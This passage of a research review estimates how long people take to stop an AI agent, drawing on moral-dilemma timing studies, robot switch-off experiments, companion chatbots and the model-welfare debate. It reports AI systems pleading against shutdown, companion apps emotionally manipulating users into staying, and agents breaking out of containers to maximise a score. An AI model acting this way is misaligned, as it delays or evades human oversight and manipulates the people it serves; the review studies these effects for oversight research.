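They compared four versions of the drift diffusion model. In the version that fitted best, the drift rate depended on conflict while the boundary stayed constant over time. The same version fitted best when the volunteers judged which of the two pictures covered more of the background. Moral and visual conflict produced different patterns of brain activity, but the timing of a choice between two similar wrongs looks like that of any other close comparison.

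Some models assume that people settle for less evidence as time passes, which would limit how long they hesitate. Zhu and colleagues did not need that assumption and kept the boundary, the amount of evidence required for a decision, constant. However, their volunteers had little reason to hurry, since nothing got worse while they looked at the pictures. A supervisor watching an agent delete files might well act on less evidence as the losses mount.

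Conflict in this experiment also has a narrow meaning, that two pictures are equally bad, which can be true without causing the viewer any anguish. This is a reason to expect moral conflict to cause some delay even in a supervisor who stays calm.

In *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* (2022), Andrejević, White and colleagues asked people to judge how someone had shared $10 with a partner. In some trials, participants knew they would soon learn how generous the partner had been in an earlier round and could then judge again. This expectation slowed their first judgement by 23 milliseconds when the two kinds of trial were mixed, and by 138 milliseconds when each kind came in its own block. In the model, a wider boundary explained the slowing, meaning that people were more cautious and needed more evidence before responding. Support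 for this explanation was much stronger in the blocked experiment.

The extra time could not have helped, because the information arrived only after the first judgement. A supervisor may likewise slow down when she expects another log entry or a colleague's reply. In this experiment the agent did nothing during the delay, but in practice whether waiting is sensible depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

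Andrejević and colleagues also found that judgements took 26 to 28 milliseconds longer for each dollar less that a person shared, and that participants' tallies started closer to "good" than to "bad". The researchers suggest that people are wary of blaming someone wrongly. If supervisors give an agent or its user the same benefit of the doubt, they start closer to leaving the agent alone, as in the last row of the table.

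Bad behaviour does not always slow the build-up of evidence, however. In the sharing task, evidence built up more slowly for mean offers than for generous ones, but *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) reports that it built up faster for negative items than for positive ones. In both studies, evidence built up more slowly when the case was less clear-cut, whether because an offer was only mildly mean or because two moral values were closely matched.

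### What a slow answer means

Much of the research on moral response times grew out of two stories about a runaway trolley. In the switch dilemma, the trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove.

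Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed a dual-process theory to explain the difference. An automatic emotional response leads people to condemn the push, while controlled reasoning about the number of lives at stake leads them to favour it. Under this theory, someone who approves of the push has to overcome the emotional response, which should take time. In 2001 the group reported that approving answers took longer than disapproving ones in dilemmas where the harm was "personal", meaning roughly that it was serious, bodily and directly inflicted on someone.

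That finding would have been valuable for human oversight because it would have meant that the delay falls mainly on people who act against their feelings. A supervisor who could stop a system only by hurting someone would then take longer to decide to stop it than to decide to leave it running.

McGuire and colleagues overturned this finding in 2009, when they reanalysed the data and found that several of the dilemmas gave no compelling reason for the harm. Nearly everyone quickly condemned the harmful acts in those stories, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the stories with a genuine conflict, people took equally long to approve and disapprove. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the 2001 effect was an artefact.

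He kept the theory, though, because by then his group had a better experiment. In 2008 they had people judge dilemmas, sometimes while also searching for a digit. In the high-conflict personal dilemmas, which were their focus, the extra task slowed answers that approved of harming one person to save several, but not answers that disapproved. This is what we would expect if approval depends more on controlled reasoning than disapproval does.

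*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times to utilitarian moral dilemmas* (2012), by Baron and colleagues, offers a simpler account. They borrowed a method from ability testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Here "ability" is a person's tendency to favour the greater good, and "difficulty" is how strongly a story discourages it. Neither answer is the default. In five sets of data, people took longest when the two matched and they were indifferent between the answers. They were also slow when they gave an answer that was unusual for them.

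One of Greene's own results fits this account well. When he divided the participants in the 2008 experiment by how often they favoured the greater good, those who often favoured it were faster when they did so, and the others were faster when they refused. Greene suspected that an additional process speeds up people who habitually count lives, but Baron's account doesn't need one. The distraction result is harder for a symmetrical theory to explain, because distraction affected only one kind of answer in both groups.

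*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) argues more broadly against inferring mental processes from response speed. In the study, 25 people each chose 70 times between a selfish and a generous way to divide money. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option. Participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so it was more often the easy choice. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that selfishness is more instinctive than generosity.

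They then changed the personal cost of generosity in a group game. Depending on the cost, selfish choices were slower than generous ones, equally fast, or faster. An experimenter can therefore produce any of these results by choosing which options to offer. An organisation that times its supervisors can skew its results in the same way. If most of its test cases obviously call for stopping the system, supervisors will look quick to stop it and conflicted about leaving it alone.

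Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion from seven studies of cooperation. People made very selfish and very generous decisions quickly, and took longer over those in between. Increasing the conflict between self-interest and cooperation lengthened response times, but encouraging people to rely on intuition did not change how conflicted they felt.

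In a commentary with the same title as Krajbich's paper, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) defended a more modest use of response times. They agreed that speed does not show whether an answer was intuitive, but argued that experimenters can add a conflict to a problem and measure how much longer people take to answer. In one reasoning task, people read that Paul almost certainly belongs to a group of nurses but has the personality of a stereotypical doctor. People who went with the stereotype took about five seconds longer when it contradicted the probabilities than when the two agreed. The researchers proposed that noticing the contradiction makes people start to think harder.

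Nothing is at stake for Paul in this puzzle, and nobody is hurt. The five-second delay therefore suggests that contradictory considerations themselves may cause most of the delay in moral dilemmas, with emotion adding to it only sometimes.

Other researchers have tested the dual-process theory's prediction that people who reason less will approve less of harming one person to save several. They have rushed participants, distracted them, tired them out or told them to think carefully. Across 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, the pooled effect is in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with unwelcome results also seem to be missing from the journals, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to zero or slightly below.

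This weakens the theory, but it is not evidence against the claim that conflict slows decisions, because those studies mostly measured which answer people gave. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that evenly balanced choices take longer. They disagree about what happens during that time, but estimating the delay does not require settling that disagreement.

### Estimating the conflict cost

*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012) has the most useful figures for an estimate. In its first experiment, 189 students read 20 stories in which harming a few people would benefit many, and said whether the harmful act was appropriate. Some students had no time limit, and the paper lists their average time for each story. For the 18 stories also used in Greene's 2008 study, it lists the times from that study too.

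Cummins and Cummins put a story in the high-conflict group if it divided the students and took them a long time. Three stories qualified: Crying Baby, Sophie's Choice, and Cancer Toddler, in which the reader can send a train towards their own terminally ill child to save five railway workers. Four stories were easy refusals, including the footbridge dilemma, and three were easy approvals, including the switch dilemma. The first two rows below come from averaging the times in each group. The later rows make the same comparison in other ways.

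| Comparison | Conflicted stories | Comparison stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 students, against easy refusals | 6.96 s | 3.45 s | 3.5 s |
| 2012 students, against easy approvals | 6.96 s | 4.53 s | 2.4 s |
| Greene's 2008 participants, against the same refusals | 5.89 s | 4.21 s | 1.7 s |
| Greene's 2008 participants, against the same approvals | 5.89 s | 5.80 s | 0.1 s |
| 2012 students, three most divisive stories against the other 17 | 6.96 s | 5.03 s | 1.9 s |
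| Greene's 2008 participants, three most divisive stories against the other 15 | 5.97 s | 5.33 s | 0.6 s |

The differences in the first two rows are too large, because Cummins and Cummins used the same students' times both to sort the stories and to compare them. If a story was slow partly by chance, the extra time helped put it in the high-conflict group and was then counted as time added by conflict. Greene's participants had no part in the sorting, so their times are a fairer test. His study included only two of the three high-conflict stories, but that explains little of the change, because the 2012 students still took 3.3 seconds longer on those two than on refusals and 2.2 seconds longer than on approvals.

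In Greene's data, dilemmas with moral conflict took barely longer than easy approvals. Much of this is due to one story, Modified Bomb, which took his participants 7.1 seconds and the 2012 students 4.7. With only three stories in a group, one odd result can move the average by most of a second. Across all 18 shared stories, the two sets of participants' answers had a correlation of 0.95, but their times had a correlation of only 0.47. This suggests that the same dilemmas divide people from one study to the next, while the time people take to answer them varies much more.

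The last two rows sort the stories only by how much each sample's own answers disagreed, without using speed. This removes the circularity and restores three stories that Cummins and Cummins left out because they fitted none of the groups. One of them, Donation, got 67% approval and still took 7.6 seconds. The slowest story, Fumes with Friends, in which the reader must choose between a best friend and three strangers, was also outside the high-conflict group. Disagreement between people is an imperfect sign of conflict within each of them, because everyone may find a choice painful and still give the same answer.

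The paper's third experiment, in which 135 new students answered six of the stories, provides another check. They took 3.98 seconds to answer the high-conflict stories and about 3.15 seconds to answer the moderate-conflict ones, a difference of about 0.8 seconds. This comparison also avoids the sorting problem, but it probably underestimates the full delay because the moderate-conflict stories still involved some conflict and the students had four seconds to think before the question appeared.

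The right comparison depends on what the supervisor has to do. Refusing an act in a story leaves things as they are, whereas stopping an AI agent requires action. Easy approvals are therefore the closer match, and compared with them, moral conflict adds 2.4 seconds in one sample and 0.1 in the other. Easy refusals are also a flawed comparison because they come from stories such as Smother for Dollars, in which, judging by the title, hardly anyone sees a case for the harm. Stories of that kind misled Greene's group in 2001.

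A reasonable estimate is that moral conflict adds one to two seconds to choices like these, with a range from zero to about 3.5 seconds. Any total delay calculated from this estimate should also reflect the range.

The figure has two problems that more dilemmas of the same type would not fix. Timing started when the question appeared and stopped at the key press, so each time includes reading a question of about 22 words. Subtracting one group's times from another's removes the reading time only if the questions were equally long. The students may also have started deciding while the story was still scrolling up the screen, and the recorded times would not include that.

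The students also judged whether an act was appropriate, and did not have to carry it out. Nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. A hospital supervisor who has to choose between delayed transfers and cancelled appointments has patients to think of, and perhaps her job. (Experiments with pleading robots, in which people have a real switch in front of them, are better on that point.)

Under the model, if higher stakes make people want twice as much evidence, a nearly balanced decision that takes two seconds in a story could take eight at work. No dilemma experiment has measured that multiplier.

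### Strong feeling without delay

Cummins and Cummins found that students hesitated less over more upsetting acts. With unlimited time, students took 4.33 seconds over stories in which someone intentionally uses physical force to harm a victim, and 6.19 seconds over stories in which the harm is a side effect and involves no such force. Many of them seem to have decided quickly because the use of force revolted them.

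In the model, a strong feeling on one side raises the drift rate, and only a feeling that opposes another strong reason lowers it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found something like this on a much smaller scale in *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation*. Thirty students had up to 1.6 seconds to classify single words, such as "loyalty" or "betrayal", as moral or immoral. When the words were more emotional, the drift rate was higher for moral words and the boundary was lower for immoral ones. Both changes should make people faster. A supervisor who is horrified by what an agent is doing, and sees no reason to let it continue, should therefore stop it sooner than one who is mildly concerned.

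Feelings can also change people's answers without changing how long they take to answer. In the third experiment by Cummins and Cummins, some students rated photographs of attractive houses before they answered, while others counted the windows and multiplied by three. A control group did neither. Rating the houses made students much less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in the two high-conflict stories, although the researchers had expected a pleasant mood to make them more willing. Approval fell from 40% to 20% in Crying Baby and from 58% to 27% in Sophie's Choice. The students who did arithmetic answered much like the control group, but took about as long to answer as those who rated the houses.

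The researchers think the stress of the conflict matters more than how unpleasant the act is. This explanation is less certain than the result, because each group had 45 students and there was one story of each type. But an organisation that looked only at response times would have missed the effect of mood.

### Deciding under time pressure

Cummins and Cummins gave other students in the first experiment a time limit of 0.2 seconds per word of the question, which came to 4.4 seconds on average. If a student had not answered by then, the borders of the screen turned red, the words "Respond Immediately" appeared, and the student had two more seconds to answer.

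Nearly all the students with a time limit answered within it. They took 2.10 seconds over easy refusals and 2.96 seconds over easy approvals, well below the times of students without a limit, who had evidently used more time because it was available. Drivers likewise take over sooner when they have less time. Part of any delay from conflict may therefore be optional, since people can cut it short when they know they must. However, the near-perfect response rate is slightly inflated because the researchers left out seven students who had failed to answer two or more stories. An overseer of AI agents would want to know about those students in particular.

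Under the time limit, students approved of the harmful act less often in the high-conflict stories and in stories where most people say yes. Their answers hardly changed in stories where most people say no. The pattern looked like a general shift towards "no".

A drift towards "no" might mean that people in a hurry prefer the word, prefer to do nothing, or fall back on a rule against causing harm. The second experiment was designed to separate these explanations. Sixty-five students gave a first answer within six seconds and then a second answer with no time limit. Half saw the usual question. The others had to say whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, so "yes" meant leaving the few unharmed.

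In high-conflict stories, students approved of the harmful act less often when they were rushed than when they could reconsider. This was true whether the question was worded so that approving meant answering "yes" or "no", so the main result was not just a tendency to say "no" under pressure.

Cummins and Cummins also took this to rule out the possibility that rushed students were choosing to do nothing, but the experiment cannot rule that out. In both versions of the question, obeying the rule against harm means doing nothing, so a student who answers "yes, it is appropriate to refuse" has still chosen inaction. Separating the two explanations would require stories in which doing nothing causes harm and the rule calls for action.

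This distinction matters for AI oversight when an agent runs by default and a person can only interrupt it. If the person prefers inaction under pressure, the agent carries on. If they prefer to avoid harm, they might stop it, or hold back if stopping it would hurt someone. These results show that a deadline can change a torn person's choice, but not which way a hurried supervisor would go. The pooled studies show that the effect across the wider literature is small at best.

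In the second experiment, students took 3.02 seconds on average when the question was about refusing and 2.62 seconds when it was about acting. The awkward wording alone added 0.4 seconds, more than the entire delay that conflict added over easy approvals in Greene's response times. If a test asks one group "Stop the agent?" and another "Refrain from stopping the agent?", researchers could easily mistake a delay caused by wording for one caused by emotional conflict.

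### From fractions of a second to lasting indecision

Emotional interference tasks produce much shorter delays than dilemmas do. In a typical task, a person sees a frightened face with the word "happy" printed across it and has to name the expression while ignoring the word. The mismatch slows the answer, usually by a small fraction of a second. Andrejević's participants lost a similar amount of time, 23 and 138 milliseconds, by waiting for more information.

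The difference makes sense because in these tasks the right answer is clear once the person has dealt with the distraction, and nobody has to give anything up. People also repeat the same simple judgement many times (242 in the sharing experiment), so they get practised at it. A person faces a dilemma only once, and the conflict remains however hard they concentrate.

A supervisor can face both emotional distraction and moral conflict. An alarming red banner over a harmless log entry is a distraction, and a delay of about a tenth of a second is plausible for it. It would be wrong to use that figure for a supervisor who believes that people will suffer whether or not she stops the agent, and equally wrong to add several seconds for every emotional cue.

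Moral conflict may delay decisions in real emergencies by far longer than the seconds measured in dilemma experiments. Nicola Power and Laurence Alison, psychologists who have interviewed commanders in the British police, fire and ambulance services, use the term "decision inertia" for when a commander keeps going over the options after further deliberation has stopped being useful, because every option seems likely to end badly. For example, a fire commander may have to choose between risking a crew's lives in an unstable building and risking the lives of the people inside by holding the crew back.

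The commander's situation is much closer to the single-boundary version of the model than to a choice between two explicit responses, because he does not have to declare that he has decided against acting. He can ask for another report, consult a colleague or wait for the situation to become clearer, and each of these looks responsible. Meanwhile the fire spreads and may eventually remove one of his options.

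Interviews are a poor source of response times. People remember their hardest incidents best, and they may describe a wait as inertia only because it turned out badly. Commanders also have to coordinate several services and often lack basic facts, so some of their delay comes from understanding the situation or getting others to act. The interviews therefore cannot provide a figure comparable to the one to two seconds from the dilemmas. But they are a reason to treat those seconds as the delay for people who reach a decision, and to count separately the people who keep looking for a better option until it is too late to choose.

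## How much time sympathy for the system adds

To study sympathy for an AI system, researchers have left people alone with a robot, told them that they could or must switch it off, and had the robot object. Written stories work poorly for this because the system has to be present to object. Two such experiments recorded how long people took, and the extra delay ranged from about one second to more than twenty, depending on the comparison. In one experiment, nearly a third of the people who heard the robot object left it running.

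### A robot that begged to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) invited 49 people, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology, to play the code-breaking game Mastermind with a robot for eight minutes. The robot, iCat, was 38 centimetres tall and had a face that could look happy, sad or angry. It suggested colours to try, giving some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

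Participants knew from an instruction sheet that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg not to be switched off. The switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial turned, like the computer HAL's in the film *2001*.

Everyone switched the robot off. The researchers excluded seven people who had received the same puzzle several times because of a software error, and four more because of other irregularities. One of those four had switched the robot off before anyone asked. The average times for the remaining 38 were:

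| Robot | Disagreeable | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent | 11.8 s (11 people) | 17.7 s (11 people) |
| Intelligent | 15.3 s (8 people) | 34.5 s (8 people) |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so almost all of this time passed before people touched it. Intelligence and agreeableness had statistically significant effects, but their size is very uncertain. The 34.5-second average comes from eight people whose times had a standard deviation of 23 seconds. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 42 seconds for the gap between the slowest and fastest groups. Bartneck and colleagues warn readers to treat the results with great care because the groups were so small.

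That gap of 22.7 seconds also doesn't measure how much time the emotional conflict caused by a plea adds. The robot begged in all four groups, so the experiment had no group without that conflict for comparison. Timing started at the experimenter's order, so it includes time when the robot was talking, and some participants may just have let a polite partner finish. The experiment does show that a robot's manner and competence affect how people respond to its plea.

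Bartneck and colleagues interpret the hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive, and as evidence that people feel they owe something to a machine that has helped them. They report no ratings of whether the robot seemed alive. However, their enjoyment ratings are evidence against one rival explanation, that people hesitated because they didn't want to end a pleasant game. Participants rated their enjoyment higher after playing with the unintelligent robot, yet they switched it off sooner.

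### Comparing an objecting robot with a silent one

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, added the missing comparison. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the robot was sociable and joked, for example, that it had eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it only recorded each answer and moved on.

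The experimenter then announced over loudspeakers that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared that it would not become light again. For the rest, it stayed silent.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 never tried to switch the robot off. Of the 42 who did not hear one, only one left it on. The people who did try took these average times:

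| Earlier behaviour of the robot | After an objection | Without an objection | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable or machine-like, combined | 10.0 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 1 to 10 s |
| Machine-like | 14.4 s | 4.3 s | 10.1 s | 1 to 19 s |
| Sociable | 6.2 s | 5.1 s | 1.1 s | −1.5 to 4 s |

The confidence intervals are approximate and, like the one for the 2007 experiment, were calculated from the published averages and spreads. After the machine-like robot objected, people's times had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, which is larger than their average. Times can't be negative, so a few very long waits must have raised that average, and a typical person probably took well under 14 seconds.

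Horstmann and colleagues started timing when the plea ended and stopped at the first push of the button. Their figures therefore measure decision time better than those from Eindhoven, but they leave out the plea itself, which would take about six seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, and any time after the first push. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help from the experimenter. Many of these people therefore had a longer response time than the one recorded, for reasons unrelated to sympathy.

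### Sympathy, surprise and curiosity

People waited longest before switching off the machine-like robot. If sympathy caused the delay, they should have waited longest with the sociable one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the machine-like robot's plea clashed with what people expected from it. After ten minutes with a machine that recorded answers, they heard it express fear and had to make sense of that before they could act. People who had met the sociable robot were already used to hearing it talk about itself.

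A further analysis supports this explanation. Participants liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision. But liking the robot did not explain how long they hesitated. The researchers conclude that the conflict was probably cognitive rather than emotional.

This conclusion is too strong, because people can feel sorry for something they don't particularly like. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight explained that they felt sorry for it and six that they did not want to act against its will. These 14 have no switch-off times, so the analysis of hesitation leaves out the people whom sympathy affected most. Sympathy may have mainly influenced whether people switched the robot off, and surprise may have influenced how long the others took.

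Sympathy could also have produced the odd pattern in the times if the people most sympathetic to the sociable robot left it on, so that only less sympathetic people were timed. The published averages make this unlikely. They imply that, of the 30 people who switched off an objecting robot, 16 had met the sociable version and 14 the machine-like one. If the two groups began at about the same size, people who met the sociable robot left it on no more often than people who met the machine-like one.

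In the 2007 experiment, however, people hesitated longer when the robot had been agreeable. Surprise does not explain this well, because an emotional plea should be less surprising from an agreeable robot than from a rude one.

Curiosity might explain both results. People may wait to hear what a clever, friendly robot says next, or to see why a dull one has suddenly started pleading. Horstmann and colleagues found that people took longer when the robot objected, except those with a negative view of robots, who took about the same time either way. Enthusiasm about technology showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the researchers suggest that enthusiasts wanted to see what would happen. Neither experiment measured curiosity directly.

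The remedy for a delay depends on its cause. A supervisor who keeps an AI agent running because she feels sorry for it may need reassurance that stopping it does no harm, while one who is waiting to see what it writes next needs a reminder that the agent is still acting while she waits.

### Switching off with no reason to hurry

Neither experiment gave people an urgent reason to switch the robot off. The game or the questions had finished, and nothing got worse while the robot stayed on. In the 2018 experiment, the experimenter said that saving the data might take a while. Like drivers with time to spare, people may have taken longer because they didn't need to hurry.

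The single-boundary version of the drift diffusion model shows how much urgency could matter. In this version, the average decision time is a ÷ v, where a is the boundary and v is the drift rate. Suppose that a is 1.5 and that sympathy lowers v by 0.3.

| Reason to stop | Without sympathy | With sympathy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (v = 0.6) | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Strong (v = 1.5) | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 0.25 s |

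With these invented numbers, the same amount of sympathy adds ten times as much delay when the reason to stop is weak as when it is strong. If the model holds for AI systems, robot experiments overstate the delay for a supervisor who can see an agent deleting files. They may be more accurate when the warning is vague and the agent seems to be doing useful work.

The wording of the instruction probably matters too. Everyone in the 2007 experiment obeyed a direct order, even though they believed they were permanently erasing the robot's personality. In 2018 the experimenter offered a choice and said nothing about erasure, yet 30% of those who heard the robot object left it on. Three of the 14 people who left it on gave the free choice as a reason. Participants rated the experimenter's wording on a five-point scale from "request" to "free choice", and the average was almost exactly in the middle,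 so they did not agree on what the experimenter wanted.

The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how many supervisors would refuse to stop a dangerous agent. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment in which everyone obeyed instructions to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, despite showing compassion for it and feeling uncomfortable. Clear instructions seem to get people to act, but not always quickly, since the group that took 34.5 seconds was also following an order.

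The 2018 averages understate the delay because they leave out the people who never acted. The experimenter returned after a couple of minutes, so the 13 people who left the switch alone after an objection could each be counted as waiting 120 seconds. That would raise the average wait after an objection from 10 seconds to 43.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The closest evidence about software comes from AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps after short conversations. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure to an average of 37% of the goodbyes, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

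They then tested the effect of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and the researchers recorded how long people stayed.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Difference from a polite goodbye |
|---|---|---|
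| Polite goodbye | 15.9 s | |
| Says it needs the user and begs them not to leave | 41.7 s | 25.8 s |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43.1 s | 27.2 s |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 s | 39.2 s |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 s | 47.3 s |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 97.8 s | 81.9 s |

The reply that most resembled a robot's plea had the smallest effect, but still added about 26 seconds (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 40). The largest effect came from a teaser that expressed no distress. Time rose about sixfold at most in this experiment, and the paper's figure of a 14-fold increase in engagement does not refer to time.

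Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Guilt did not explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained part of the extra time after the teaser. Anger led people to write more messages but did not explain the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little in a single short conversation, because guilt usually depends on closeness. Their result therefore doesn't show that guilt would be weak in someone who has used the same companion for a year.

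The messages suggest that much of the delay came after people had decided to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it or otherwise softened their exit. One person reassured Jessie that it had been more than enough. In the sequence from warning to stop, this politeness is part of acting on the decision rather than making it. A supervisor who has decided to stop an agent might likewise answer its last message first.

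These times are only a rough guide to how long people take to stop an AI agent, since leaving a chat does not switch anything off. Jessie could do no damage while the person stayed, and participants had been told they could chat for as long as they wanted. Reading and answering a teaser also takes time, even for someone who feels no conflict. An operator who can kill a process from another window doesn't have to message it first.

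A later experiment with 1,160 people found that the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers did not repeat the test with the needy plea, whose effect might depend more on familiarity. In another experiment, people who read the plea reported a stronger intention to stop using the app than people who read a neutral reply, with averages of 70 and 46 on a 100-point scale. A plea may therefore delay someone but still make them more willing to get rid of the system later.

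### Attachment and later shutdowns

Other research describes how people feel about switching a system off but does not measure how long they take. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them. A researcher then asked them to press the arm's power switch to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, while for the others the arm slowly folded itself up first.

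Of the 20 students who saw the arm stop abruptly, 17 described it in negative terms, such as dying. Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up did so, and most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. Even an arm with no face, voice or plea made people think of death. The students had already pressed the switch, so these reactions cannot have delayed that shutdown, but they could make someone slower to press it next time.

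A gentler shutdown might not prevent this. Students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more likeable, intelligent and alive, and people in the 2007 experiment hesitated longer before switching off a robot that was agreeable and intelligent. The slow folding also makes the arm take longer to stop. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of shutdown makes people act faster the next time.

Long use creates stronger attachments than two minutes of sorting screws. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied what users of five Reddit forums wrote about losing AI companions. Users who described their companion in strongly human terms tended to express intense grief. One married man had uninstalled an app because he was spending more and more time with a character in it. He wrote that he knew she was only lines of code but felt broken anyway. A supervisor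 who is attached to an agent may therefore be slow to intervene even when she is confident that it feels nothing.

The forum posts also suggest a drawback to pausing a system instead of terminating it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change to their companion was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Someone attached to a paused agent might likewise keep trying to bring it back. Forum posts cannot show how common these reactions are, because people who delete an app without regret have little reason to write about it.

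No published experiment appears to have timed people shutting down a language-model agent while it objected. The closest estimates are about 5 extra seconds (plausibly 1 to 10) when a robot pleads, and 26 extra seconds when an AI companion pleads in a chat with nothing at stake. The first is the better starting point for decision time, because the researchers timed how long people took to use a real switch and subtracted the time taken by people who heard no plea. That estimate applies only to people who eventually act.

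### The dispute over model welfare

Concern for an AI system's possible interests, usually called model welfare, could lengthen this delay. It might lead a company to train systems that are more likely to object to being stopped, and might lead people to take those objections more seriously. Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued publicly about model welfare in 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which is used in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. It says that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but considers the possibility serious enough to call for caution. In response, Anthropic has interviewed an older model about its preferences when retiring it, and has banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models.

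In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems are not conscious and that training them to think they might be is dangerous. He thinks a system that believes it has interests may act as though it is entitled to freedom and protection, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that he repeated the warning in a later interview.

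He also argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status show only that its training worked, because Anthropic trains it on a document that describes that status as uncertain. This is a good reason not to treat an AI agent's plea as proof that it can suffer. However, a model's denials would not be evidence either if its developer had trained it to deny having feelings.

Anthropic's position rests partly on uncertainty about whether a system has interests. If it does, ignoring them could be a serious wrong, and modest precautions take little effort. Claude's constitution also gives a practical reason for describing Claude in human terms. Claude learned from human writing, so Anthropic expects it to reason with human concepts anyway, and thinks encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable.

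Suleyman says he shares Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely, despite their dispute (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*). Microsoft and Anthropic also have commercial interests in the argument. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic but wants to eliminate what it pays for Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

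Suleyman objects to a passage that invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help Anthropic, because he thinks the term carries too much legal and historical weight. But a system could refuse a task and still accept being shut down. Suleyman also points to an incident in which about 1,200 agents, told to maximise a benchmark score, worked together to break out of their containers, and he asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. The incident is strong evidence that people can lose control of agents, but weaker evidence about model welfare, because the agents broke out without believing they had rights.

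Some experimental evidence supports his concern. *Consciousness Cluster*, a 2026 study by Chua and colleagues, trained models to claim that they were conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that the models also began to express sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for more autonomy, although the training text mentioned none of these. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than training it to say it was.

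The same models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, which counts against the claim that such beliefs make a system impossible to control. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can help with ordinary work and still resist when someone tries to stop it. The training also taught the models to say they were conscious, whereas Anthropic's constitution leaves that question open.

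A model that expresses sadness but obeys every command could still delay a person trying to switch it off. The robots in the switch-off experiments did not resist either, and their words alone made people hesitate. A system can produce such words without being trained about its own welfare. Companion apps already send pleading messages to users who are leaving, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to companies' interest in keeping people on the app. To learn how much training about model welfare adds to the delay, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without it, then compare how often they object to being stopped and how long people take to stop them.

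## Adding the delays into one estimate

No published study appears to have measured how long people facing a moral conflict take to stop an AI agent that is pleading to keep running. The closest is the switch-off experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, which timed only the decision and put nobody at risk. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers told people to hit a robot and timed how long they took to stand up and do it. Most hesitated for less than 25 seconds, but the published distribution of times excludes three people who refused.

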